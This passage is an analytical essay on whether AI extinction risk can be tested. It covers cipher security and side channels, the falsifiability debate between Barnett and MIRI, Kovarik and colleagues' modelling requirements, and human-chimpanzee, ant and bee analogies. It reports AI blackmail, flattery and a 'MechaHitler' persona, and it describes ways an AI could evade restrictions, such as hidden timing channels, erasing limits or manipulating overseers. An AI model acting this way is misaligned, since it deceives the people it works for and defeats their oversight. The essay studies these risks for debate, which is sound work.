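| Message | S (18) | T (19) | A (0) | Y (24) |
| Random key | Q (16) | F (5) | M (12) | J (9) |
| Enciphered message | I (8) | Y (24) | M (12) | H (7) |

The recipient subtracts QFMJ from IYMH and gets STAY. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can try all 456,976 possible four-letter keys. One of them, WKRD, turns IYMH into MOVE. Others turn it into FIRE, HELP and every other four-letter combination, and the eavesdropper cannot tell which key is right.

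If he believed before the interception that the message was STAY with probability 70% and MOVE with probability 30%, he should believe the same afterwards. Exactly one key turns STAY into IYMH, and exactly one turns MOVE into it, so IYMH was equally likely either way. By Bayes' rule, the probability of STAY is now

(0.7 × 1/456,976) / (0.7 × 1/456,976 + 0.3 × 1/456,976) = 0.7.

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof that a message encrypted with a one-time pad stays secret however capable the codebreaker is. The proof requires the key to be truly random, secret, at least as long as the message, and never reused. In the 1940s Soviet code clerks used some pages of key twice, and American codebreakers managed to read parts of the messages. The proof did not cover those messages because the key had been reused.

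The proof also covers only secrecy. An attacker who correctly guesses that the message is STAY can work out the key, replace IYMH with CTHN, and make the recipient read MOVE.

### What the proof leaves out

A cipher machine can leak information through physical effects that the mathematics of the cipher doesn't include, which engineers call a side channel. According to a history by the US National Security Agency, an engineer at Bell Laboratories discovered one in 1943 while testing a machine that encrypted military teleprinter messages, often with one-time tapes. An oscilloscope across the laboratory jumped whenever the machine worked, and the jumps revealed the message. To convince doubtful officers, Bell's engineers listened from a building about 80 feet from an army code centre in New York. Within hours they had recovered about three quarters of the text.

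Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each option at random a third of the time will break even on average against any opponent, however good at psychology. But this assumes that both players choose at the same moment. Commenters on Heninger's post mention a robot hand, built by a Japanese laboratory, that cheats by watching the human player's hand with a high-speed camera and responding before anyone notices the delay.

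### Limits that do not depend on the agent

Shannon assumed nothing about the attacker's methods, so a new method of attack cannot refute his proof. The proof depends on how the key was made, who has seen it, and what the machine gives off. A defender can investigate these things without knowing anything about the attacker, although the Bell engineers showed how easy it is to miss a leak.

Most everyday encryption offers a weaker kind of protection. The widely used RSA system depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring must be difficult for ordinary computers, but nobody has found a fast way to do it either. A more capable agent might find one, so a planner who relies on RSA is guessing about the agent's abilities.

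The laws of physics apply to every agent, provided we have them right, but the limits they set are often too loose to help. Light takes about 19 milliseconds to travel from New York to London, so nothing an AI does in one city can affect the other sooner than that. This delay is too short to help defenders who need several minutes to respond. Chaos sets a more useful limit on plans that require an exact forecast and allow no later corrections. It limits an agent much less if the agent can keep observing and adjusting, so defenders have a reason to cut off its access early.

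Limits on communication can also hold however intelligent the agent is. If an AI can answer only yes or no, its answer gives the operator at most one bit of information. But if it can also choose which of 1,024 moments to answer at, the timing can carry another ten bits, and a designer who counted only the words would miss most of the information the AI could send. Even if the designer accounts for every bit, the limit applies only to how much the AI can tell the operator. A single "yes" can still do great harm if the question was whether to launch a missile.

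## The case that the claimed risk cannot be tested

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares object that nothing anyone could observe today would count against the prediction that a superintelligence would kill everyone. They think such a prediction is a poor reason to halt a technology.

### What makes a claim testable

The philosopher Karl Popper called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. He thought the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory, which explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority, failed this test. Popper imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler could explain both by saying that the first man needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein took more of a risk with general relativity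 when he predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice as much as Newton's theory suggested. Astronomers could check this during the solar eclipse of 1919.

A theory that fits every observation equally well gets no support from any of them. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after the observation = odds before × P(observation if the theory is true) / P(observation if its rival is true)

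Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot secretly has hostile aims. If a hostile chatbot would hide its aims well enough to give friendly answers 99% of the time, exactly as often as a harmless one, the chance stays at 20% no matter how many friendly answers it gives. If a hostile chatbot would be friendly only 90% of the time, one friendly answer lowers the chance to about 18.5%, and twenty independent ones lower it to less than 4%.

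The rule also stops people from counting only the evidence they like. Anyone who would become more worried if they saw an AI lie has to become at least slightly less worried if they look for lies and find none.

### Demands for a testable hypothesis

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear of extinction from AI unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were getting into a danger zone. His firm invests in AI companies, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but does not refute it.

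The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more narrowly to using extinction probabilities to justify policy. In a 2024 essay they considered three ways of arriving at such a number. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but there are no past AI extinctions to count. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists. The third is to rely on forecasters' personal judgement, but a single event is almost no evidence of how good that judgement is. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen. The first gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%, so it is only weak evidence in favour of the first forecast.

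This objection also applies to low estimates of the risk. A government that does nothing because it puts the risk at one in a thousand is relying on the same kind of guess.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a similar complaint in the discussion under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a post about MIRI's plan to argue for halting dangerous AI development. He thought that several people at MIRI put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused, while his own estimate was below 20%. He argued that a model that could support such a sweeping claim should also yield new predictions about the years before the disaster, so that others could test it.

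Yudkowsky answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. Barnett called this a cop-out, but other participants gave good examples. For example, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1/2^60, less than one in a billion billion.

Physicists can be that confident because they have measured the half-life on enormous numbers of other atoms. Most good forecasts of an endpoint have similar support. Climate scientists who make predictions for 2100 also make them for 2040 and 2070, and an astronomer who expected an asteroid to hit the Earth could usually say where to look for it beforehand. One participant offered Leonardo da Vinci as an exception, because Leonardo guessed from watching birds that people would fly, centuries before anyone had a working design. Barnett accepted that endpoints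 are sometimes easier to predict. But Leonardo's reasoning showed only that flight was possible, and Barnett was disputing the 80% figure, not the claim that superintelligence is possible or that it could be dangerous.

He also rejected the comparison with Stockfish, in which a beginner can predict that the engine will win without predicting its moves. He thought the comparison left out too much, including whether people and AIs are really playing a game that only one side can win, whether all the AIs would be on one side and all the humans on the other, and whether winning means killing everyone or just ending up with more resources. Answering these questions would make the claim more specific and easier to check.

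### Claims about what an AI would want

Barnett later returned to the subject with Erdil and Besiroglu in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a long reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents and hopes eventually to automate all work. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would probably put Mechanize out of business.

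Barnett and colleagues mainly criticise the book's account of an AI's aims. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. They think predicting what a trained AI will want once it has power is as hard as it would have been to predict that natural selection would produce creatures who enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory of training that also predicts something about existing systems, but they don't demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They call a theory that predicts only the behaviour of future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable".

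Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems in their online supplement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT began flattering its users after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI with "alien drives" would behave this way. Barnett and colleagues answer that the evidence fits a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives, because Hitler was human and people flatter and blackmail each other all the time.

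The theory that an AI would have human drives is not easy to refute either. People have done almost everything, from baking for their neighbours to committing genocide, so almost anything an AI did could be attributed to human drives. To test one theory against the other, someone would have to name in advance a behaviour that only one of them allows.

Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its aims, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She may be generous, or she may be planning to poison everyone. Both theories explain the cookies, but nobody takes the second seriously without specific evidence. That is sensible, but mostly because we already know so much about coworkers. By Bayes' rule, evidence that two theories predict equally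 well should not change our relative confidence in them, and the two sides start from very different beliefs about AI.

The essay claims both that evidence can't contradict Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and that evidence does contradict it, because millions of people use AI every day and, the essay says, rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. If that counts against the theory, the theory is falsifiable and has so far done badly. The two claims would be compatible if the theory once made predictions and its supporters reinterpreted them when they failed. Barnett and colleagues say something like this. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that systems as capable as today's would be so easy to make behave in a friendly way, and afterwards claimed that their views had always allowed for it. That would be a fair criticism of the two as forecasters, but their original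 theory could still be right or wrong.

Barnett and colleagues have a rival theory that is easier to test. Evolution can change a brain only through the genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They compare it to how children learn, noting that a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very likely condemn it too. So they expect an AI's behaviour to follow its training closely. Researchers can check this by training a network on chosen material and then putting it in unfamiliar situations. The results would apply most directly to networks about as capable as the one tested.

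The essay ends by calling the book's method closer to theology than to science. The philosopher John Danaher had made a different version of this comparison in 2015.

### Claims about what an AI could do

None of this bears much on whether a hostile AI would win. Barnett and colleagues even accept that people whose descendants were genetically engineered for intelligence over many generations could end up able to defeat everyone else easily. They just think there would be time to notice problems and correct them on the way. (Yudkowsky and Soares think people would get only one try.)

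Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, has a separate complaint about claims of ability. *What if superintelligence is just weak* quotes him as saying that many people in AI safety assume a superintelligence could "do anything". If they did, no obstacle anyone pointed out could count against their view. The reply is that an AI would only have to be better than we are to wipe us out, not all-powerful. This more modest claim is partly measurable, since people can compare an AI with human experts on a particular task, but it is harder to measure how much better the AI would have to be.

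Readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* have raised a related difficulty. The book describes many routes to disaster, and if a critic rules one out, the others remain. That alone doesn't make an argument untestable. Engineers check the many ways an aircraft can fail one at a time, and a critic could in principle rule out every entry on a finite list in the same way. But if the list ends with "or some way that nobody has thought of", the argument can't be fully tested, because a critic can't examine that entry.

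The claim that we would lose by means we cannot list is a claim that a winning strategy exists. One example is enough to confirm that something exists, but failing to find an example doesn't refute it. MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, contained several claims of this sort, such as that an AI could be charismatic, make money or prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. A dull chatbot would not have refuted the claim about charisma, because a later one might be more charming.

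The opposite claim, that no winning strategy exists, is easier to test because one successful attack refutes it. That is why cryptographers invite attacks on their designs.

In noughts and crosses, a failed search for a hidden strategy can prove that none exists, because the search can cover every possible game. No search can cover every possibility in a domain as rich as the physical world, so even a long failed search by good attackers is only some evidence. Yudkowsky argues that this richness makes a more capable agent dangerous, but it also makes the claim about the agent's abilities hard to test.

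### Untestable compared with what?

The best-known reply to Barnett came from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who once worked at OpenAI. In his comments under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, he argued that a theory can only meaningfully be called unfalsifiable relative to another theory. If two theories predict the same observations until the disaster, no earlier evidence can favor either one. The optimist's theory is then as untestable as the pessimist's, so an optimist who rejects the pessimist's theory for being unfalsifiable is misusing the idea.

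Another defence of the pessimists compares their position to that of someone watching a dog in a burning room, who warns that the fire will spread, the room will get hotter and the dog will die. A listener who thinks the fire is about to go out will soon find out who is right, but one who agrees that it will spread and thinks the dog will somehow survive will see nothing to settle the matter until the end. On this view, the pessimists made plenty of risky predictions against people who doubted that general AI was coming, and lack one only against people who expect it to arrive and be harmless.

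The picture is persuasive partly because everyone knows what fire does to dogs. The critic in that exchange preferred a comparison to someone who predicts a supernatural catastrophe, and who should perform a smaller miracle or two before people give away their possessions. Both comparisons assume an answer to the question in dispute, which is how well we understand the cause of the predicted harm.

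Another participant in the MIRI discussion argued that a claim can be falsifiable when its negation is not. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the claim that he will never return, but no number of ordinary days could refute the claim that he will. Kokotajlo answered that ordinary days do count against the claim that he will return, but only very slightly. If believers thought the chance of his returning on any given day was one in a million, a thousand uneventful days would reduce the odds on their claim by about 0.1%. The other participant was asking whether an observation could logically contradict a claim. Kokotajlo was asking whether it should change anybody's confidence, which is the more useful question for someone deciding how worried to be.

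The claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is falsifiable in the logical sense. It would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with current methods and people were still alive long afterwards. Years that pass without a superintelligence don't test the claim, because it is about what happens once one exists. If the claim is true, people probably would not survive to see it confirmed.

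Calling a claim unfalsifiable does not show that it is false. Otherwise, whenever neither a claim nor its denial could be tested, both would be false, which is impossible. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* illustrates this with a story about a company called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated, whose spokesman promises with certainty that it will repay investors in two years. An epistemologist suspects fraud but admits that he cannot say when the company will collapse, since new investors might keep it going. The spokesman then calls the epistemologist's theory unfalsifiable. The epistemologist is right to be suspicious, and an auditor could help him by checking whether the company earns anything or just pays old investors with new investors' money. Similarly, when nobody can safely test the final prediction about AI, it is worth testing the mechanism behind it.

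Barnett's remaining complaint is mainly about confidence. A person may reasonably give an untestable claim a 10% or 30% probability, but needs strong reasons from elsewhere to give it 90%. Barnett did not apply the complaint to everyone worried about the risk. Kokotajlo described his own views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, and Barnett agreed that "unfalsifiable" was the wrong word for them, because Kokotajlo had published detailed predictions about the next few years.

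### What a useful model would need

Scientists who cannot run an experiment often study a model instead. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what kind of model could help evaluate the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They name the hypothesis after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

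They explain their method with an argument about a rocket. Bob says it will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model doesn't have to be accurate in every respect to help settle this, but it does have to include a Moon that moves. Kovarik and colleagues take a common argument for extinction and ask of each step what a model would have to include:

| Step in the argument | What the model must include | An example that lacks it |
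|---|---|---|
| Designers cannot fully specify what people value | Things like happiness and harm must be built up from simpler parts | A game with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" |
| An AI with a badly specified goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources | The AI can change or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, a virtual conference site full of objects that do nothing |
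| Enough disruption kills everyone | Some outcome stands for human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst result is a crash |
| Restrictions on a powerful AI fail | At least one way round them, such as other agents to work through, copies of itself, restrictions it can damage, or facts its designer doesn't know | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

They illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It might promise to put a bystander in charge of the Earth in return for help, build a second robot without those orders, or rub out the chalk. It might also discover a way of "hacking" its overseer's mind that nobody had foreseen. This is strong cognitive uncontainability, and a model can include it if the model's builders know the hidden fact and the AI's designers do not.

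Whatever the argument, the model must meet two further requirements. First, its builders must at least have tried to represent the real thing. Chess, for example, is a poor model of a war between two medieval kingdoms, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about a conflict with AI from Deep Blue. Second, an outstanding team of experts must be able to find nearly the best strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly the best. A model that fails this second requirement can still be used for experiments, but not for rigorous proofs.

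The requirements are hard to meet together. Experts can solve some forms of poker, but poker does not include a world that could be dismantled or people who could go extinct. The real world has every feature in the table above, but nobody can solve it. Kovarik and colleagues think that each added feature makes a model harder to analyse, and none of the examples they use to compare the conditions can be solved in this way. They do not prove that no suitable model exists.

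Experiments on real systems could be dangerous. The most direct one is to build a very powerful AI and see what happens, which nobody should do unless they already know that the hypothesis is false. Indirect experiments also tend to require more powerful AI, so they add to the danger if there is one. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods.

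They take no position on whether the risk is real, or on whether anyone could build an AI able to pursue a goal to such extremes. Their result therefore doesn't support critics who want to dismiss the danger because science cannot detect it, or pessimists who want to treat the lack of a good model as a warning. It does answer part of Andreessen's challenge, by giving a reason why a real danger of this kind might have no convenient test.

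### Which parts people can test

Kovarik and colleagues suggest splitting the question into smaller ones that simpler models could handle. *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* proposes that OpenAI make bold, falsifiable public statements about how well it can control its systems, if possible on a point where optimists and MIRI expect different results. An undeniable failure would change many people's minds, but a success would be less informative because it would concern only the systems OpenAI had at the time.

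The argument for expecting defeat combines claims that differ a great deal in how far people can test them before a catastrophe:

| Claim | Testable before a catastrophe? | How |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger player can win by moves that the weaker one did not foresee | Yes | Play games, including some with rules that only the stronger side knows |
| An AI can find attacks that human experts have missed | Yes | Let it search software that experts have already checked |
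| An AI that cannot use one forbidden method will look for another | Yes, for existing systems | Block methods one at a time in a closed environment |
| Training gives an AI aims that its designers did not intend | Partly | Compare training with behaviour in new situations; more capable systems may differ |
| Investigators can discover an AI's hidden aims | Partly | Train an AI to have a secret aim and ask a separate team to find it |
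| Controls that work on weaker systems go on working on stronger ones | Partly | Try each control on successive models; the step to superintelligence remains untested |
| Nearly any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to extinction | Only in simplified models | Study one step of the argument at a time |
| A superintelligence could defeat humanity from a weak starting position | No | Exercises can test single steps, such as gaining money or access, but not the whole conflict |
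| The winning method would be one that nobody had listed | No | A failed search for such a method is weak evidence against it |

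## What the human-chimpanzee comparison supports

People who expect to lose to a superintelligence often compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, with the AI in the place of humans. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about six million years ago. The human line evolved brains roughly three times as large, and humans now decide which forests to cut down and which chimpanzees to protect, an outcome no chimpanzee could have foreseen or prevented.

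Stuart Russell's version of the comparison, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is the "gorilla problem" of whether people can keep control of their own future once machines are much more intelligent than they are. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line by accident. People would similarly give rise to the machines, but AI developers could decide not to build them.

People use the comparison to support three different claims:

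- A small difference between minds can lead to an enormous difference in power.
- The weaker party cannot model what the stronger one will do.
- The weaker party fares badly.

A claim on this list can be true when the others are false. For example, a pet cat has no idea how its owner earns a living, but it may live comfortably.

### How chimpanzees are faring

Africa once had one to two million chimpanzees and now has fewer than 460,000, according to Wessling, Whiten and colleagues (2025), in *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*. That is about one chimpanzee for every 18,000 people. Some older estimates are lower, such as the 2003 range of 172,700 to 299,700 quoted by Humle, Maisels and colleagues (2016) in *Pan troglodytes, Chimpanzee*, the species' entry on the international Red List of threatened species. Later totals don't show a recovery, because they include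 a large population in the north of the Democratic Republic of Congo that earlier maps left out. Humle and colleagues suspect that the species will lose more than half its numbers between 1975 and 2050.

The western chimpanzee has declined the most of any subspecies. Its population fell by 80% between 1990 and 2014, to about 52,800, according to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*.

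Poaching is the greatest threat to most chimpanzees. Hunters sell the meat, and wire snares set for other animals also catch chimpanzees. Farms, plantations, mines and logging destroy the forest they live in. Disease, especially Ebola, is another major cause of decline. Females usually go about five to seven years between surviving infants, so populations recover slowly.

Killing or capturing chimpanzees is illegal in every country where they live. Most of the harm to them comes from people who want meat, timber, metal or farmland, and hardly any comes from people who want the species to die out.

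### Brains and accumulated knowledge

The threefold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees is large, though small compared with its apparent effect. That effect took a very long time to appear. The oldest known fossils of our species are about 300,000 years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. For the some 96% of our history before farming, we had roughly the brains we have now and were no great threat to chimpanzees as a species.

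The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains the delay in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He thinks people owe their power mainly to cumulative culture, the practice of learning what earlier generations knew and adding to it, and much less to individual cleverness. He describes an experiment in which researchers gave the same puzzles to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on puzzles about space, quantities and causes, but did far better when they had to learn the answer by watching someone.

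Henrich also collects stories of explorers who died in places where other people lived comfortably. In 1845 Sir John Franklin led an expedition into the Canadian Arctic, and ice trapped his ships near King William Island. All 129 men died. Inuit families had lived in the area for generations. Their brains were no bigger than the sailors', but they knew how to hunt seals through the ice and what to wear.

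If Henrich is right, a larger brain alone gave our ancestors little power. It still may have been essential, since nobody has managed to teach a chimpanzee chemistry, however good the school. A simple calculation shows how a small mental difference could matter so much and take so long to show. Suppose each generation learns a fraction *r* of what its parents knew, and makes new discoveries equal to a fraction *g* of it. The group's knowledge is then multiplied by *r* + *g* in every generation. Let *g* be 0.05:

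- A species that passes on 94% of its knowledge multiplies it by 0.99 each time, and slowly loses what it has.
- A species that passes on 96% multiplies it by 1.01. After ten generations it knows only about 10% more. After a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years, it knows about 21,000 times as much.

The numbers are invented, but they show why the size of a difference can be a poor guide to its effects. Two percentage points matter so much here because the two species fall on either side of a threshold. They would matter much less between species that passed on 30% and 32%. The history of chimpanzees and people therefore supports the claim that a small difference *can* lead to an enormous one, but it gives no reason to think that most small differences do, or that the effect is sudden.

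### Whether AI could make another such gain

The Danish philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that people have already crossed the important thresholds and that nobody can cross them again, just as biologists can discover evolution only once. One he names is thinking and communicating in symbolic language, which took people from having no concepts to having some and eventually gave us physics and biology. The other is improving on their ancestors' tools, which took them from having no cumulative technology to having some. Vinding calls these zero-to-one differences. An AI might predict the motion of the planets slightly more accurately than we do, or harvest more energy, but he thinks such improvements are merely quantitative.

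Vinding concludes that the human-chimpanzee comparison leads people to overestimate the chance of one AI suddenly becoming far more capable than everyone else. Human power grew through exchanges among many people over thousands of years, so a better "brain" in a single machine might achieve little by itself. He adds that this is no reason for complacency about AI.

Chimpanzees have culture, but little of it seems to build up. Wessling and colleagues report that researchers have found more than 40 kinds of tool use that chimpanzees probably learn from each other, such as cracking nuts with stone hammers. If our great advantage over chimpanzees began as a difference of degree in how reliably we learn from others, a further difference of degree might also matter a great deal. A difference of degree can also decide a conflict. An army with a thousand times as much energy to use as its enemy is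 almost as dangerous as it would be if the enemy had none.

AI might also have a zero-to-one gain of its own. Several commenters on the LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggested candidates. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years. She can write a book or take on apprentices, but she cannot copy her skill directly into another person, and it is lost when she dies. An AI can copy everything it has learned in minutes. Its copies might share new memories with each other, and one system might be an expert in every field, so it could spot medical uses for a chemistry result that doctors might otherwise miss for decades.

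Nobody knows how much power these abilities would add. The post's author agreed that AI could be much better than people at storing and passing on knowledge, but suspected that starting to accumulate knowledge was a larger step than any remaining one. The author said the question was open and had seen no good reason to be 90% confident that there would be another step that large.

The long delay in human history is less reassuring than it seems, because an AI can start with most of human culture instead of starting from nothing. Developers train language models on much of what people have written, and today's models owe a lot to that culture. One commenter pointed out that someone with the right computers and programs in 1950 could not have done much with them, because there was no Internet for the model to learn from.

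### Knowing that you lack a model

Chimpanzees can learn about particular human dangers, and some have learned to disarm snares. As far as anyone knows, they have never wondered what people might invent next. People can wonder what AI might invent next, and they have written thousands of pages about it.

Vinding thinks the comparison fails most clearly on how well the weaker side can understand the stronger one. Chimpanzees understand almost nothing about human science or politics, while people already have general theories of computing, physics and competition, which Hanson and Naam expect to hold for any future mind. Even someone who doubts that these theories would help much in a conflict should accept that we, unlike chimpanzees, can recognise that our list of threats is incomplete and act on that.

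People have sometimes defended themselves quite well against something they did not understand. In 1377 the city of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, ordered travellers from places with plague to spend a month in isolation before they entered. Nobody identified the bacterium that causes plague until 1894. The rule didn't keep plague out entirely, but it could stop some infected travellers from bringing it in, whatever its cause. A hostile AI, however, might study the rules and look for a way round them, which a bacterium doesn't do. Knowing that some facts are missing also doesn't supply them. Knowing that he was ignorant of physics would not have helped the householder who could not understand a sketch of an air conditioner to design one.

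So people are in a better position than chimpanzees to take precautions, especially before the more capable agent exists. Whether people could model the agent depends on how far it surpasses them.

### Humans who serve ants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers a much wider gap. A person cannot give an example of a plan that no person could think of, so he uses ants instead. He assumes that ants have somehow got humans to do what they want, and writes short memoirs by the humans. The humans are perfectly loyal. Things go wrong anyway, depending on what the ants have asked for:

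| What the ants allow or reward | What the humans do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar jobs, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Do these jobs well and never study disease | An infection destroys colonies, and nobody knows why |
| Whatever gives the humans the satisfaction of killing anteaters | Breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies | Some anteaters eat a lot of ants before the spears hit them |
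| Research and advice, but no direct action | Tell the ants where to find food and predators | They cannot explain infection to an ant, and a fungus spreads |
| Research, and any action an ant would recognise | Lead infected ants away from the others | An antifungal drug is forbidden, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | Fill other planets with laboratories to protect it | Ants can never live anywhere else, even if they would like to |
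| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | Set up a council to work it out, and build spaceships for ants | Nobody can check the answer with the ants |

If the ants forbid every action they can't understand, they rule out the antifungal drug, but if they permit such actions, they may get anteater farms, which they could not have foreseen and could not understand even after the humans explained them. Conitzer suspects that with a real superintelligence we might never find out what had happened, whereas in most stories about AI that pursues a goal too literally, the reader can see the mistake coming.

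Conitzer acknowledges that the comparison with ants is limited, since ants did not create humans, and both ants and humans are products of evolution, while an AI is not. He also thinks many people who work on AI alignment have a smaller gap in mind than the one between humans and ants. For example, an AI might be worse than people in some respects but so much faster, or so much better at engineering, that it could release an organism that killed everyone. He finds this only slightly more realistic than the idea that AI will surpass us in everything. People might understand a great deal about such an AI and still fail to stop it.

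He allows that some things may still be beyond us. Quantum physics is a century old, and physicists still have no good intuitive understanding of it. That is some evidence of a limit, but physicists use the theory very successfully anyway, and a defender might also manage without full understanding.

### Chimpanzees, lions and leopards

Human treatment of chimpanzees is one case of a more intelligent species living alongside a less intelligent one. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* considers others. Chimpanzees are cleverer than lions and leopards, but they don't control the future of either, and lions and leopards sometimes kill them. The author, who claims no expertise in zoology, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls the area or wipes out whatever threatens it.

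Adding lions, whales and thousands of other species to the list of animals that people dominate would not improve the sample much, because humans would be the dominant species in every case. The evidence is consistent with intelligence giving an animal this kind of power only above some threshold. We can learn very little from it about what happens when one party above the threshold meets another that is further above it.

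A commenter on the post also objected to treating such encounters as fights that only one side can win. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to explain why animals of the same species often settle disputes without serious injury. In the usual version of their model, two animals want something worth *V*. A "hawk" fights for it, and a "dove" gives way to a hawk. Two doves each get *V*/2 on average. When two hawks meet, one wins *V* and the other loses *C* through injury, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. If *C* is greater than *V*, the fraction of hawks in the population settles at *V*/*C*. For example, if *V* is 2 and *C* is 10, 20% are hawks.

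The result depends on the fight being dangerous for both sides. If the prize outweighs the injury, fighting is always the better strategy and the doves disappear. A superintelligence that could win at almost no risk to itself would be in that position, but one that people could still damage badly might prefer to bargain. The commenter added that a less clever player can sometimes win by making a threat it cannot take back. Chimpanzees had no way to threaten us like that, but people who controlled an AI's electricity supply might be able to threaten the AI.

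### The parable of the bees

In the "parable of the bees", another argument for optimism, scholarly bees in 10,000 BC notice that people are becoming more capable and warn that this could end in catastrophe. They are right that there is some danger, but they overrate it because they haven't considered that people might one day want bees to pollinate their crops.

On this view, powerful agents with different aims usually end up in one of three arrangements. They may benefit each other, as bees and farmers do. They may avoid each other, as most swimmers avoid jellyfish. Or the stronger may ignore the weaker, as people ignore plankton. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with one. By this argument, greater ability alone should not make catastrophe more likely.

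Counting how many species humans live with peacefully is a useful correction for anyone who thinks only of chimpanzees. But most of those species, such as plankton, have little that we want and cannot interfere with us. Humans, by contrast, occupy a lot of land and use a lot of energy, and we could try to switch an AI off or build a rival to it. The count also mixes species that are thriving with species that humans have not yet harmed.

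Mutual benefit lasts only as long as both sides have something to offer. In 1915 Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules. By 1960 tractors and lorries had taken over the animals' work and only about 3 million were left, even though Americans had no hostility towards them.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that an AI would bother to deal with us often say that we don't trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks they are wrong about why we don't, because ants could do many jobs we would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks behind walls, or leaving our kitchens.

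Grace estimates the ants' wages. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants would need 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. She calculates that a colony of meat ants moves about 70 grams a day, based on how long it takes to strip a carcass, and guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than 50 grams. The ants could therefore clean the floor for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

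Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them. They can't understand an offer, and may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. This obstacle would not apply to an AI, which could talk to us. We also would not have to share all its concepts, since a bargain can be as simple as "Go over there and we won't kill you." Even a creature with no skills can save a stronger one some trouble by getting out of the way.

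Grace concedes that we may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, because ants can do things that people can't, while AI may one day do everything people can. Even if AI and people can talk, trade also requires that the AI prefer a bargain to taking what it wants, and that people have some reason to believe it will keep its side once it no longer needs them. Her argument shows that a large gap in ability doesn't make trade impossible, and it may apply best to a period in which AI is powerful but still depends on human work.

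### When the stronger party doesn't care

Being ignored is safe only if the stronger party leaves alone the things the weaker one needs. Until the mid-1990s, much of central Africa was roadless forest where few people lived. Humle and colleagues report that governments have since assigned almost all the unprotected dry-land forest in the central chimpanzee's range to logging companies. The companies built roads to move timber, and hunters now use them to reach the chimpanzees and carry out the meat. This counts against the idea that greater ability leaves the odds unchanged, because as people became able to do more in the forest, they did more there, and chimpanzees had fewer places to avoid them.

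Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026) reports that the 35,803 populations tracked by one index, which covers 5,790 species of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians, shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022. The most commonly reported threat was habitat loss or degradation. In Africa the average fall was 80%, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Wildlife Population Plunges By 80% in Five Decades, WWF Warns* (2026).

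The 73% figure is an average of proportional changes in population size, not the share of wild animals that have gone. About half of the populations are stable or growing, which partly supports the parable of the bees, since living near people is not always disastrous. But the other half have done terribly. If half the populations had stayed exactly the same size and all of them counted equally, the rest would have had to shrink by about 93% to give that average. A planner who expects more capable agents to ignore him therefore can't assume that he will be safe.

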